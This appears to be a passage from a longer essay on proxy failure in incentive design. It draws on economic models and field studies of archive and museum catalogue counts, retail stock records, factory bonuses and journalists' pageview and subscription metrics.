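With k at 0.5, counted output rises by a third and value falls by less than 2%. Near the best split, an hour is worth almost the same in either task, so moving a few hours between them reduces value only slightly. If the hope of promotion also led the archivist to work an hour and a half longer, the archive would gain. With k at 3, the archivist would have to work 62.5 hours a week in total to make up the loss. An archivist who cared only about the count would need 200 hours, more than the 168 in a week.

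The example also assumes that the archivist divided the week perfectly to begin with. An archivist who dislikes cataloguing and gives it only two hours a week produces a value of 137, and a modest reward for updates would raise it.

### Whether the measure responds to the same work as the goal

Counting more of the job helps only if effort changes the count in roughly the way it changes the goal. George Baker developed this point in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992). As Holmstrom and Milgrom describe his model, the worker puts effort into the wrong situations because the measure is an imperfect guide to what effort is worth. A nurse may know that a patient needs an hour's conversation today, while the ward's figures would improve more if the nurse spent that hour on paperwork. If the hospital rewards the figures strongly, the nurse has a reason to do the paperwork instead.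 The employer therefore does better with a weaker reward than standard theory suggests.

A simplified version with two tasks shows how much depends on the match between the measure and the goal. Suppose an hour on the first task adds 1 to the goal and an hour on the second adds 2. The worker is motivated only by the reward, and the cost of effort on each task is half the square of the hours. If the employer could reward the goal itself, the worker would do 1 hour of the first task and 2 of the second, for a net gain of 2.5 after subtracting the cost of effort. If the measure counts only the first task, the best possible reward gets 1 hour of that task and none of the second, for a net gain of 0.5, or 20% of what was possible. If the measure gives equal credit for an hour on either task, the best reward gets 1.5 hours of each, for a net gain of 2.25, or 90%.

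In general, if an hour on each task adds f₁ and f₂ to the goal and g₁ and g₂ to the measure, the share of the possible gain that the employer can get is

(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)² / [(f₁² + f₂²)(g₁² + g₂²)]

as long as f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ is positive. If it is negative, the employer should not reward the measure at all. The share is 100% when the measure gives the tasks the same relative importance as the goal does. Doubling every number in the measure changes nothing, because the employer can halve the reward per point.

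A score can correlate well with merit and still be a poor thing to reward. Rewarding nurses for attending conferences, for example, can be a mistake even if careful nurses attend more of them.

A recent example is ranking staff by their use of AI tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write. Finlayson (2026), in the opinion piece *AI success depends on business outcomes, not usage vanity metrics*, argues that these "tokenmaxxing" leaderboards are misguided. A token count measures what employees consume, which may track the firm's goal for a while if the firm mainly wants hesitant staff to try the tools, but tracks it poorly after that. An employee who solves a problem with one short question ranks below a colleague who has an AI agent redo the same job all night. Carefully reading the results may use no tokens, so the ranking gives employees a reason to do less of it.

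### Store managers and their stock

Retail is a good place to study diversion because shops can eventually count both their sales and their stock. A store manager has to sell goods and look after them by preventing theft and damage, keeping shelves full and keeping the computer's stock figures correct. DeHoratius and Raman (2007), in *Store manager incentive design and retail performance*, studied Tweeter Home Entertainment Group, an American electronics chain that changed how it paid its managers. The new plan gave sales more weight relative to shrinkage, the retail term for stock lost through theft, damage or error.

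Managers responded by focusing less on preventing losses and more on selling. Sales and losses both rose. After allowing for other influences on both, DeHoratius and Raman associate the change with a profit improvement of 4.2% of sales. Effort moved towards the task that had become more rewarding, but the company gained from it, and the old plan had probably made managers too protective of the stock. The company did not assign the new plan to stores at random, so something else may explain part of the gain.

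Stock figures can be badly wrong even when pay does not encourage anyone to distort them. DeHoratius and Raman's later study, *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were wrong. DeHoratius and Ton (2015) report in *The Role of Execution in Managing Product Availability* that the average error was nearly five units, or 36% of the quantity the store was meant to hold. About 58% of the wrong records showed more stock than the store had. Almost every product that had run out still appeared in the system as available, so head office couldn't see the shortage. Staff at all these stores had the same incentives, so incentives can't explain why some stores kept worse records than others.

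A total can also be right when the records behind it are wrong. DeHoratius and Ton describe cashiers who scan one bottle twice when a customer buys two flavours of a drink at the same price. Suppose a shop has ten bottles of cola and ten of diet cola, and a customer buys one of each, but the cashier scans the cola twice. The customer pays the right amount, and the system correctly shows 18 bottles in total, but it lists eight of cola and ten of diet when there are nine of each. An auditor who checked only the total number of bottles or their total value would find nothing wrong. If this keeps happening, the system will reorder cola the shop already has and fail to reorder diet cola when it runs out.

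Even a correct stock record may not help the customer. At the bookseller Borders, the average store had 3.3% of its range, or more than 6,000 products, in storage with no copy on the shop floor. About 18% of the customers who asked staff for help wanted something that the store had but nobody could find. These stores were doing well if judged only by the stock figure. Museum inventories have a similar problem, with objects that no supplier can replace.

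Stolen goods stay on the record until somebody counts the stock, so a manager can keep recorded losses low by delaying the count. Some managers may also falsify the records. In The Nation's *Former Managers Allege Pervasive Inventory Fraud at Walmart*, three managers allege that irregular stock accounting was pervasive in the company's North Carolina operations, and one says that superiors tolerated and even encouraged false records that hid losses. These allegations concern gaming the measure rather than diverting effort to it, but they suggest why a company should be careful about rewarding managers for low recorded losses when the same managers control the records.

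Managers might also have a reason to report too little stock. Dai, Ke and Ryan (2020), in *Incentive Design for Operations-Marketing Multitasking*, model a manager who must both attract customers and keep goods available. When a shop sells out, head office can't tell how much more it could have sold, so it gives the manager the benefit of the doubt, whereas it takes unsold stock as a sign of weak selling. Under the bonus plan that would be best if managers reported honestly, a manager can therefore lose a bonus by having more stock left, and may hide some to make the shop appear sold out. In the model, this problem disappears if head office has even a rough measure of unmet demand, such as a waiting list, and it then has no need to police the manager.

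Neglecting to check stock can reduce sales. Rekik, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, studied about 24,000 products in 11 stores of a British grocer and again found that about 65% had wrong records. A full count raised a store's sales by about 11% over the next two months. The whole gain came from products that had less stock than the system listed, as one would expect if the count prompted the system to reorder them. The estimate comes from comparing two matched stores, so the true effect could be quite different. Counting also does not always make records more accurate. Rekik and colleagues cite a 1960 study of a US government supply facility, where the procedures for correcting discrepancies caused about 80% of them.

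### Quantity and quality in Chinese factories

To show that a reward for one task harms another, researchers need to measure the task that the employer doesn't. Hong, Hossain and colleagues did this in a Chinese factory experiment, described in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018). They introduced a bonus for the quantity workers produced, which managers could already see, and hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. According to an earlier version of the paper, the experiment included 126 workers and more than 2,200 data points.

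The bonus's effect depended on how workers were already paid. Hong and colleagues found that among workers with a flat base wage, quantity rose greatly and quality fell sharply. Among those whose base pay already depended on the number of pieces they made, quantity rose only slightly and quality didn't change. A manager who looked only at quantity would have seen an improvement in both groups.

The second group had probably settled on a balance between speed and quality long before the bonus. If so, the existing rewards may be harmful even if a new one does no further harm. A university that has counted publications for thirty years might double their weight in promotion decisions and see little change in teaching, because professors had already shifted their time from teaching to publishing.

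Hong and colleagues write that most earlier studies had not found a sharp trade-off of this kind. The trade-off could also be weaker or stronger in professional work than in factory work. Professionals may care more about the quality of what they do, which would reduce the diversion of effort. But diversion could also be greater, because a patient or a reader may not discover careless work for years, if at all, while an inspector can judge a factory product in minutes.

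### When employers want effort to move

Rewards are often meant to move effort from one task to another. A hospital that starts recording how often staff wash their hands wants them to spend more time doing it, and accepts that they will have less time for something else. To show proxy failure, an employer therefore has to compare the value of what people now do with the value of what they gave up, not just show that their behavior changed.

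Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov (2021) made such a comparison in a randomised trial at a large retail chain. The chief executive asked some store managers to do what they could to stop employees from leaving. The quit rate fell by a fifth to a quarter for nine months, and fell again after a reminder. The managers spent more time on personnel matters and less on customer service, but sales didn't suffer, and the company as a whole benefited. A request from the chief executive was enough to move their effort, so professional bodies that publish a count "for information only" should not assume that it will leave people's work unchanged.

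Performance pay can also raise the result the employer wants, especially when the measure covers most of the job. In a field experiment at another retail chain, pay linked to an objective measure of profit increased profits significantly (Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang, 2021, *Information Provision, Incentives, and Attention*). Profit is a broader measure than sales because careless discounts and costly mistakes can reduce it. Few professions have a measure that broad. A hospital's profit doesn't measure its patients' health, and an archive doesn't make a profit.

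The form of the reward matters as well as its size. *Bonuses Versus Commissions* (2013) examines a drug company that replaced bonuses for meeting a sales quota with commissions on sales. Using 14,000 monthly observations from 458 sales territories, the paper reports that sales productivity rose significantly. But the commissions also led salespeople to neglect tasks that didn't directly affect their measured output. Under the old plan, they had less reason to do so once they had met the quota, because further sales in that period didn't increase the bonus.

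A credential can work like a quota or a commission. Someone who has to publish five papers can go back to teaching after the fifth, while someone competing for a single post has a reason to keep publishing, because each extra paper may improve their chances.

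## Counting record updates in libraries, archives and museums

Libraries, archives and museums can count catalogue work with almost no effort, because catalogue software usually records every change. This makes the number of changes a tempting proxy for the real job, which is to look after a collection and help people find things in it.

### Catalogue records and finding aids

A catalogue record is a structured description of something in a collection. For a museum object, it might include an identifying number, the maker, the date, the storage location and the *provenance*, which is the history of its ownership. An archive can't easily describe every letter in a politician's papers this way, so it usually describes the papers as a group in a *finding aid*, a document describing who created them, what they cover and what is in each box.

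Many archives publish finding aids online in XML (Extensible Markup Language), which labels the parts of a text so that software can tell them apart. For example, the labels in `<unitdate>1872</unitdate>` identify "1872" as a date rather than a price or a shelf number. Encoded Archival Description (EAD) is a standard set of these labels for finding aids. Because archives share the labels, one website can search the finding aids of hundreds of archives at once. Software can check that a file has a date in the right place, but not that the date is correct.

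### From an edit to an annual report

Suppose an archivist corrects a finding aid and saves it. The software changes the "last modified" time and logs the record's number, the archivist's user name and the time. At the end of the year, someone counts the log entries and reports the total as "records updated".

That total doesn't show what the edits were. Removing a comma adds one line to the log, and so does correcting the name of an artist. If the system keeps every old version of a record, software can show which characters changed, but a trivial edit can change as much text as an important one. Rewriting "3 May 1872" as "1872-05-03" replaces all ten characters with ten others that give the same date. Changing "Rembrandt" to "school of Rembrandt" also adds ten characters, but it means the museum no longer attributes the drawing to Rembrandt himself. A manager needs evidence from outside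 the record, such as an old sale catalogue, to judge that edit.

EAD3, the 2015 version of the standard, lets archivists note whether a person or a machine made each revision and describe the change. A manager would learn much more from reading these descriptions than from only counting them.

The British Museum's *Report and Accounts for the Year Ended 31 March 2026* (2026) states that staff checked and updated 10,000 records for the Middle East collection. The checks may have been thorough, but the figure would be the same whether each one took a minute or an hour.

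### Two archivists compared

In this invented example, an archive has 20,000 records with ten fields each. Ana runs a script that changes the date format in 5,000 records. Ben spends the same month on 12 collections of family papers that the catalogue lists under the wrong owners. He finds the right owner for nine. For the other three, he finds only that no evidence supports the listed name, and he deletes it.

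Ana has made 5,000 updates and Ben has made 12. The archive also calculates a completeness score, the share of fields that are filled in. Ana's script leaves the score unchanged, because the date fields were filled in both before and after. Ben's work lowers it slightly, because he emptied three fields that held a wrong name.

To see whether readers benefit, the archive searches for 100 questions that readers have asked and counts how many bring up the right collection in the first ten results. Before either change, 62 do. Ben's corrections raise the count to 69. Ana's script raises it to 74 if the search software couldn't read the old dates, because 5,000 records were then missing from every search limited by date. If the software could already read them, the script doesn't change the count.

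| Measure | Ana's date script | Ben's provenance corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Records updated | 5,000 | 12 |
| Change in filled fields, out of 200,000 | 0 | −3 |
| Questions answered, if the software could already read the old dates | 62 to 62 | 62 to 69 |
| Questions answered, if it could not | 62 to 74 | 62 to 69 |

Ana's month may therefore have been the more useful one, and not all batch edits are gaming. But the log would look the same if her script had helped no one, and if promotion depended on updates, Ana could run a second script next month to change the dates back. The search test is also incomplete, because a family trying to recover a looted painting needs its provenance to be right even if nobody else ever asks about it.

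Completeness scores are popular because a program can calculate them. Europeana, a website that collects records from European museums, libraries and archives, sorts descriptions into tiers from A to C. The higher tiers require, among other things, more text labelled by language and more links to shared lists of people, places and subjects. These features are useful. For example, a program can translate a description more reliably if the text is labelled as Polish. But a link to the wrong painter can raise the score as much as a correct link.

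Generative AI makes both counts easier to raise. A language model can draft a title, a summary and subject headings from a scanned page in seconds, so an archive can fill empty fields in thousands of records overnight. For a collection with no description at all, a rough draft may be much better than nothing. But a model may also supply a plausible date or maker where the evidence supports none, and an archivist who deletes that made-up detail will lower the completeness score, as Ben did. As drafting gets easier, more of the archivist's value lies in checking, which neither count measures.

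### What archives and museums count

The Society of American Archivists' *Measures and Metrics*, a 2016 draft written jointly with the Association of College and Research Libraries, uses page views as the basic measure of online use. An archive counts views of its website, finding aids, exhibitions and digitised objects, excluding views by its own staff and repeated loading of the same page where possible. The draft also includes downloads and the time people spend on a page. It suggests that this time may reveal the value of the content, but a long visit can equally mean that the reader can't find what they need, such as a box number. A companion standard covers holdings, such as the number of collections and the space they occupy.

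Page views give some information about what readers want. *Mass Representation Defined* (Custer, 2013) examined three years of data on East Carolina University's online finding aids. The most-viewed fifth received about 71% of the views in the first year and 76% in the third. Reading-room visitors had also requested 78% of the collections in the top fifth, so online interest was a fair guide to interest in the papers themselves. The university used the figures to choose collections to digitise, and a curator used them to find some of the least-viewed collections and improve their descriptions.

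A change to a website can also easily alter the measure. During the study the university added tabs to its finding aids for leaving notes, viewing digitised objects and requesting material, and opening a tab counted as another view. In the third year, 90 of one collection's 408 views came from the new tabs. Only collections with digitised material had a tab for viewing it, so digitising a popular collection could raise its views further and strengthen the case for digitising more of it. Custer expected the new tabs to bias later counts in this way.

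An archive can also ask its users how well it supports their research. Archival Metrics, a project of three North American universities, produced tested questionnaires for this.

Accreditation is a formal credential held by British museums rather than by their staff. The Welsh Government's *Museum Accreditation Scheme standard* (2019) requires a documentation policy approved by the museum's governing body. The museum must also show that it follows nine basic procedures from Spectrum, the UK's standard for managing collections, or that it has a plan to do so. These include recording what enters the museum, tracking where objects move, keeping an inventory and cataloguing. The Welsh Government's *Museum Accreditation Scheme guidance* (2025) retains both requirements, though Arts Council England's *An update on Accreditation* says the scheme is being redesigned.

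A museum can therefore be accredited with a large backlog if it has a credible plan to clear it. This is reasonable, because demanding a complete inventory at once would exclude many small museums or push them into writing careless records. But the plan becomes a proxy for the work. *Documentation planning*, a Spectrum procedure, advises museums to put the inventory first, divide the backlog into manageable projects and celebrate "quick wins". Quick wins may keep a small team motivated, but a manager who only wanted to raise the count would choose them too.

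All of these measures apply to institutions, and none sets a quota of updates for individuals, but they could affect individuals through performance appraisals. The British Museum uses performance management to align employees' objectives with departmental plans, so a department's documentation target could become a curator's personal one. At American universities where librarians have faculty status, a tenure committee could consider how many records a librarian has produced. These possibilities are not evidence that committees reward the count, so the archivist promoted for 4,000 updates remains hypothetical.

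### Why a backlog can be worse than a poor record

The best argument for counting is that careful work on one collection delays work on all the others. Mark Greene and Dennis Meissner made this case in a 2005 article, *More Product, Less Process* (MPLP). They held that *processing*, the work of arranging and describing papers, was not keeping up with acquisitions. According to *A Defense of Preservation in the Age of MPLP* (2015), they saw this as the most significant problem facing most archives. Archivists were sorting papers item by item and removing staples and paper clips from one collection while readers could not use others. Greene and Meissner proposed doing the minimum that would let people use a collection, and more only where the collection justified it.

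Some invented figures show the trade-off. Suppose detailed processing takes 20 hours a box and light processing takes 4. In 1,000 hours, an archivist can open 50 boxes to readers with detailed processing or 250 with light processing. If each use of a lightly processed box takes readers and staff an extra hour, detailed processing saves time overall only for boxes that people use more than 16 times.

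Perhaps few boxes pass that test. In the third year of the East Carolina study, fewer than 6% of the finding aids drew half of the views. If boxes are used as unevenly, an archive does best to list everything briefly and then return to the few collections that readers use most. In an archive with a large backlog, the number of boxes open to readers is therefore a much better proxy than the number of edits to existing records.

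*Getting More for Less* (2006) describes a trial of this approach at the University of Montana. When the archivist arrived there in 2003, staff had little record of what was in about 3,000 feet of material. The new method reduced processing time and the backlog, but these results don't show whether readers found what they needed.

Archivists took up the idea quickly. Van Ness observed that by 2010 it had inspired grant programmes and mostly glowing discussion at professional meetings, while critics had largely kept to blogs and mailing lists. One objection is that metal fastenings can rust and damage paper over the decades. *A Defense of Preservation in the Age of MPLP* points out that few authors had examined how the method affects preservation, and offers ways to preserve material efficiently.

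Another objection is that light processing moves work to the reading room. If a box list says only "correspondence, 1920–1950", a reader or staff member has to search the whole box, and the processing figures don't include that time. Greene later acknowledged questions about the effect on reference services, and also complained that some archivists had reduced the method to a rule against removing staples and that some archives had swapped one rigid procedure for another. An archive that leaves every staple in place but labels its boxes too vaguely to be useful defeats the rule's purpose.

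Cataloguing backlogs remain common in Britain. In a survey with 218 responses, the National Lottery Heritage Fund's *Understanding how UK museums manage collections in storage* found that gaps in inventories and catalogues limit public access and risk management. About 60% of museums said their stores were full, but 83% were still collecting. For archives, The National Archives' *Collections management* describes cataloguing grants of up to £50,000 and a tool for deciding which collections to catalogue first.

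### The British Museum thefts

Missing records can also help a thief. In August 2023 the British Museum announced that objects including gold jewellery, semi-precious stones and glass were missing, stolen or damaged. The Independent reported that George Osborne, the chair of trustees, put the number at about 2,000 and suggested that the museum had no complete catalogue. *British Museum to digitise collection* (Bailey, 2023) reports that Osborne said the thefts had begun 20 to 25 years earlier.

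Checking the store against the catalogue will not reveal that an object is missing if the object has no record. Some of the objects did have records, but the museum told MPs in 2023, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that someone had altered records to conceal what had happened. A count of record updates would have included those alterations.

An independent review recommended that the museum finish documenting its collection and close the gaps in its registers, Civil Society reported. For security reasons, the museum released only four of the review's 30 pages, according to *BM review seeks tighter security*, an article carried by the Council of Australasian Museum Directors. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge how much the missing records contributed compared with weak security or misplaced trust.

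Figures on theft also depend on good records. According to UK Parliament's transcript of a hearing in April 2026, a senior official told MPs that England's 15 national museums had recorded four cases of theft or missing objects in four years. The loss of about 2,000 items from the British Museum counted as one case, as did the loss of a single cannon from outside the Royal Armouries. A museum with a poor inventory is likely to report fewer losses than it has suffered. Completing the inventory may make its figures look worse, much as better recording raised the number of reported thefts in Chicago.

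The museum responded with a five-year programme, costing about £10 million, to document and digitise its collection. The University of Kent (2026) puts the collection at roughly eight million objects. In October 2023 about a million objects had no documentation, and the museum had 2.4 million records to upload or improve. Blooloop quotes Mark Jones, then interim director, saying "more than half is already done", which could refer to those records or to the whole collection.

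By 2026 the British Museum had put records of almost five million objects online, about three-fifths of the collection. Its account of the year's work lists results by department. Staff had finished digitising the paper registers of the oldest British and Irish material and photographed 90% of the Africa collection. The coins and medals department had added 70,000 images in a year. These results can't be added together to show how much of the programme is complete, because some are records, some are images and some are shares of a collection. An object that has been photographed may also still have a poor description.

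For much of the period of the thefts, the museum's official indicators did not measure documentation. Since 2008/09 it has reported a set of figures to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which funds it. The eleven in the latest accounts cover only visits, visitors' opinions, income and loans. A writer for Museums + Heritage Advisor explains the neglect of cataloguing similarly: "It doesn't make money, it doesn't bring in visitors". The indicators did not create the backlog, but a museum could neglect its catalogue without scoring worse on them.

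The museum's figures are also less reliable than they look. Recorded website visits fell from 34.2 million to 26.5 million in 2022/23, which the museum attributes to new cookie-consent software that reduced the data it could record. The loans indicator counts a venue each time it borrows, so the museum reported 144 UK venues for 2025/26 when it had lent to 136 different ones.

In June 2026 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee urged DCMS to set clear metrics for national museums and consequences for those that miss them, according to the Museums Association's *Government failing to protect national museums from security threats watchdog warns* (2026). At the committee's April hearing, a DCMS official had warned that tying grants to a formula would increase perverse incentives. For example, a museum with a very successful exhibition might lose part of its grant.

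Laura Pye, who chairs the Collections Trust, wants museums to commit to inventory records for all their objects when they next apply for Arts Council funding. In the Museums Association's *Getting to grips with our collections* (2026), she argues that museums must know what they hold before they can share it, support research or use AI. This target is harder to inflate than a count of updates because each object counts only once, however often someone edits its record, and an auditor can check a record by looking for the object on the shelf.

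The percentage does not measure how much the records contain. One reader, who has documented a collection alone for many years, replied that there has been time for little beyond basic entries. This person has not yet written down most of what they know about the objects and expects to retire within five years. Their museum could reach 100% in the same year that it loses most of that knowledge.

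## Pageviews as a measure of journalists

Pageviews can earn a news site money, unlike edits to a museum catalogue, so publishers have a stronger reason than archives to reward the count. Pageviews are also harder to criticize as a bad proxy, because a publisher funded by advertising may want the pageviews themselves.

### What a pageview records

When someone opens a story online, a measuring program such as Google Analytics adds one pageview to the story's count. Someone who opens the same story three times in a day adds three pageviews but only one *unique visitor*, because that figure counts each device or internet address once in a given period. Neither figure shows whether people read past the headline or learned anything.

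Much of a story's pageview count is outside the journalist's control. *Clickbait Crime News?* (Ben-Menachem, 2026) draws on interviews with 58 crime journalists in 40 American newsrooms. One of them, a court reporter, said clicks often depend on whether somebody posts the story on Reddit or Google puts it on its homepage.

Search engines can also lower a reporter's pageviews. The research review *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in which Google's AI search summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by about 40%. A reporter whose readers come mainly from search could lose much of that traffic without writing any worse.

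### How the count reached pay and promotion

In 2005 American newspapers took in about $49 billion from advertisers and $11 billion from readers, according to Capozza and colleagues. A printed paper sold its stories as a bundle, so nobody could tell how much a single story, such as a report on the local council, had earned. Online, a publisher can earn advertising money from each article, often at a price per thousand views. At a hypothetical price of $5 per thousand, a story with 200,000 views earns $1,000 and one with 2,000 views earns $10, whatever each cost to report. This weakens publishers' incentive to use the income from popular stories to pay for investigations. By 2022 newspapers' advertising income had fallen below $10 billion, and nearly half of that was digital.

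Once software could count the visitors to each story, managers could add up the totals for each writer. Gawker Media, an American network of blogs, did so openly. *The Traffic Factories* (2015), a study of three companies by the sociologist Caitlin Petre, describes the rules at Gawker in 2014. Each site had a monthly target for growth in unique visitors and received a bonus for beating it. The company also compared each writer's salary with the traffic their stories brought in, and expected to pay no more than $20 per thousand visitors. A writer on $60,000 a year needed three million visitors a year, or 250,000 a month. Writers who fell short for a long time risked dismissal, and anyone who wanted a 10% raise had to sustain traffic growth of roughly 10%.

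Some local newspapers had similar rules. A court reporter told Ben-Menachem about a newspaper that tied raises and bonuses to several measures, including an average of three stories and two replies to readers' comments a day. After a reporter's video of a dancing police officer went viral in 2014, the newspaper required staff to find another dancing officer every year. Ben-Menachem also cites earlier research in which editors promoted journalists who went along with the metrics.

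Accounts like these can't show how the same people would have worked under other rules. Gawker probably attracted writers who were already competitive, as Petre acknowledges. Randomly assigning people to different rules removes this problem.

### The Kenyan experiment

*Incentivizing Engagement* (Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a Kenyan news site that bought short articles from freelancers. The writers needed no qualifications and chose their own topics. The site paid 100 Kenyan shillings, about $1, for each article that passed a basic editorial check.

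For five months from September 2017, 72 writers stayed on this flat rate and 74 were paid per click. Another 71 could choose between the two contracts. The site assigned writers to the three groups at random and didn't tell them that the new contracts were part of an experiment. Its editors didn't know which contract each writer had.

Under pay per click, an article earned nothing below 400 views and 100 shillings at 800 views. Each further thousand views added 12 shillings, so an article with 5,000 views earned about 150. The site set these rates so that, at past levels of traffic, writers could expect to earn as much as before. But the new contract was much riskier, since at those levels 27% of articles would have earned nothing and nearly 11% would have earned at least twice the flat rate.

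| Outcome | Average on the flat rate | Effect of pay per click |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per writer per day | 0.62 | −0.46 (−74%) |
| Views per writer per day | 724 | +771 (+107%) |
| Views per article | 1,320 | +3,925 (+297%) |
| Earnings per writer per day, in shillings | 62 | −30 (−49%) |
| Earnings per article, in shillings | 100 | +54 (+54%) |
| Reported preparation time per article, in minutes | 31 | +8 (+25%) |
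| Share of articles about politics | 35% | +33 percentage points |
| Share of articles about national stories | 38% | +19 percentage points |
| Editors' quality rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.7 | No detectable change |

The rows come from separate estimates, and the ones for individual articles cover only days when a writer published, so the rows don't multiply together exactly.

The writers' daily views doubled while the site's payments to them halved, so the cost of a thousand views fell from about 85 shillings to about 21. An earlier draft of the study, *Media and motivation* (Balbuzanov, Gars and Tjernström, 2019), reports that the site moved all its writers to pay per view after the experiment. The rise in total views narrowly misses statistical significance in one of the study's checks, but the changes in output, earnings and topics hold in all of them.

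Output fell mainly among writers who disliked risk. Those who had described themselves as willing to take risks published about as much as before. This fits the researchers' model, in which a cautious writer submits fewer articles when an uncertain payment replaces a guaranteed fee.

The shift to politics may be smaller at other times and places. Kenya held a presidential election in August 2017 and, after its Supreme Court annulled the result, another in October, so political stories probably attracted more interest than usual in those months. Writers on the flat rate also wrote less about politics than before, perhaps because editors rejected stories that pay-per-click writers had already covered. The gap of 33 percentage points therefore combines a rise in one group with a fall in the other. A site that put everyone on pay per click might see a smaller change.

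Editors rated articles for accuracy, depth, impartiality and style, and found no difference in quality between the contracts, so the extra preparation time seems to have gone into attracting readers rather than better reporting. But writers on pay per click used 17% fewer positive words in their headlines, and the text of their articles became more negative. They also appeared to use more hostile or abusive language, though this result disappears in two of the three checks.

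The trial's 2017 registration, *Media and Motivation* (Balbuzanov, Gars and Tjernström), proposed to measure quality by sharing on social media, but technical problems prevented this. The editors' ratings used instead were probably the better choice, because shares are another measure of popularity.

Balbuzanov and colleagues also conclude that the contract may have reduced writers' well-being, because writers earned less and spent longer preparing each article. They did not measure stress or satisfaction. A writer who produces a quarter as many articles and spends 25% longer on each works about two-thirds less in total. Some writers may have been content with half the income for a third of the work, though anyone who depended on the money was worse off. The group that could choose its contract is better evidence of what writers wanted. Only 31% of them chose pay per click, and even some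 who could attract large audiences preferred the flat rate.

The Kenyan study doesn't measure what readers learned. Two other experiments, both summarised by Capozza and colleagues, come closer, and both are clear cases of proxy failure. Berger (2026) offered German journalists money for attracting attention, and they wrote more negative and more emotional headlines. In a matching experiment with readers, attention-grabbing headlines attracted more readers, but those readers learned less. Serra-Garcia (2026) asked American freelancers to summarise scientific studies. Those with an incentive to attract attention wrote summaries that got more clicks and contained less information.

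### One dashboard in different newsrooms

Pay per click made Kenyan freelancers publish less, but traffic targets made Gawker's writers publish as often as they could, probably because their contracts differed. The freelancers no longer got a guaranteed fee for each article and could stop writing whenever they liked. Gawker's writers had salaries and needed high total traffic to keep them. They found traffic hard to predict, and one told Petre that posting was like playing the lottery, where buying more tickets improves the odds. The same writer said that frequent posting left no time for longer, reported features, a diversion of effort that the multitask model predicts.

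Gawker later also tried to reward conversation with readers. Managers told writers to join the discussion under at least 80% of their posts. Some said they could easily meet the target by replying "great point!" or something similar. A real conversation took time away from posting, which put the traffic bonus at risk.

Like Gawker, The New York Times subscribed to Chartbeat, a service that shows how many people are on each page at that moment. But when Petre interviewed the paper's staff between 2011 and 2015, editors could generally see the figures and reporters could not. Annual evaluations considered how often a reporter's stories reached the printed front page, but not their online traffic. Some staff feared that reporters would start chasing celebrity stories. Editors also worried that reporters would misread the numbers, and one complained about colleagues who demanded a better position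 on the homepage because their story topped the most-emailed list.

Front-page placement is also a proxy, for the editors' opinion of a story, so reporters had a reason to please editors instead of a mass audience. The Times could use this measure partly because of its prestige and its family ownership, which had long protected its newsroom from commercial pressure.

Chartbeat tried to steer clients away from raw traffic. Its main screen prominently showed how long readers spent on a story and what share went on to a second page, and the company argued that these figures rewarded good journalism. But many of the Gawker writers and editors Petre interviewed largely ignored them and watched the dial that showed the current number of visitors. Showing better measures did little while bonuses and raises still depended on traffic.

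Angèle Christin, a Stanford researcher, found a similar contrast between a newsroom in New York and one in Paris. According to Ben-Menachem's summary, reporters in the more hierarchical New York newsroom dismissed clicks and kept to editorial standards. In Paris, where the division of labour was looser, journalists treated traffic as a rough sign of how much a writer mattered in public debate. Christin told Stanford News (2018) that journalists "put traffic numbers to their own uses and for their own ends."

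Reporters may believe that traffic has no influence on their work even when their editors choose assignments to meet click goals. One editor told Ben-Menachem that managers set click goals for each reporter, but that telling a reporter to bring in 200,000 clicks a month never goes well. The editor instead looks for stories that will meet the goal, assigns those, and leaves reporters some time for what they care about.

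### Where the effects were smaller

Many of the crime reporters in Ben-Menachem's study didn't need to change their work, because crime stories were already popular. A reporter whose pay had once depended on pageviews recalled colleagues compromising their integrity, but said that court stories drew enough readers without that. Some reporters and editors kept covering jails and prisons even though few people read the stories. One of these editors could run a few unpopular stories because their desk had the best numbers in the newsroom. Reporters on education or local government, whose stories tend to attract fewer readers, probably have less freedom, but the study didn't include interviews with them.

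Editors can also override the metrics. When the cardinals elected a new pope in 2013, software at The Sun, a British tabloid, recommended placing a story about the singer Katy Perry above that news. Petre reports that the paper's digital editor said a human being has to intervene in such cases, which came up every day.

Clicks may influence whether editors continue a story more than whether they cover it at all. Sen and Yildirim (2015), as summarised by Capozza and colleagues, found that stories with more early clicks were more likely to receive follow-up coverage. Cagé, Hervé and Mazoyer (2022) found that, among similarly newsworthy stories, those with more attention on social media also got more coverage in mainstream news. The effect was stronger at outlets that depended more on advertising.

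Following readers' interest can produce good journalism. An editor told Ben-Menachem that the newsroom kept investigating a story about a girl killed by her father because it drew heavy traffic. The reporters found material that the editor thought they would otherwise have missed.

### From pageviews to subscriptions

Between 2015 and 2020 many American newspapers put their stories behind paywalls and began counting *conversions*, or how often readers became subscribers. Editors told Ben-Menachem that routine crime reports produced few subscriptions, while investigations, profiles of victims and stories unavailable elsewhere produced many. Reporters who despised pageviews accepted this measure more easily because it rewarded work they already valued.

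Martin, Pfiffer and Vasserman (2026), in *What do news readers want?*, tested the editors' belief with four years of records from a newspaper in a large American city. The newspaper let non-subscribers open two to four articles in a 30- or 60-day period before asking them to pay. Readers couldn't see how many free articles they had left, so the article they were trying to open when the request appeared was largely a matter of chance. The researchers used this to estimate that an average article by the newspaper's local news reporters was worth about twice as much to readers as one by its entertainment writers.

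They then modelled how the newspaper would assign a fixed number of journalists. It would cut local news, local events and sports and greatly expand entertainment to maximise traffic, but do the reverse to maximise subscriptions. These predictions rest on one newspaper's data, which cover the Covid-19 pandemic, a period that probably raised the value of health reporting in particular.

The study also gives a reason to be wary of reading time, which Christin suggested to Stanford News as a possible alternative to traffic. Martin and colleagues found that measures based only on how people spend their time substantially underestimate the value of news about subjects such as local politics and public health. People will pay for access to such news even if they spend more time on something else.

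Conversions work less well as a measure of an individual reporter. If a reader opens three articles about a school closure, then hits the paywall on a restaurant review and subscribes, a simple count credits the restaurant critic. Among the readers most likely to subscribe, about 95% of a subscription's value came from access to the whole paper and about 5% from the article that triggered the request to subscribe. An editor looking at one reporter's conversions for a month has too few records to average out such accidents, as a researcher with millions of paywall records can.

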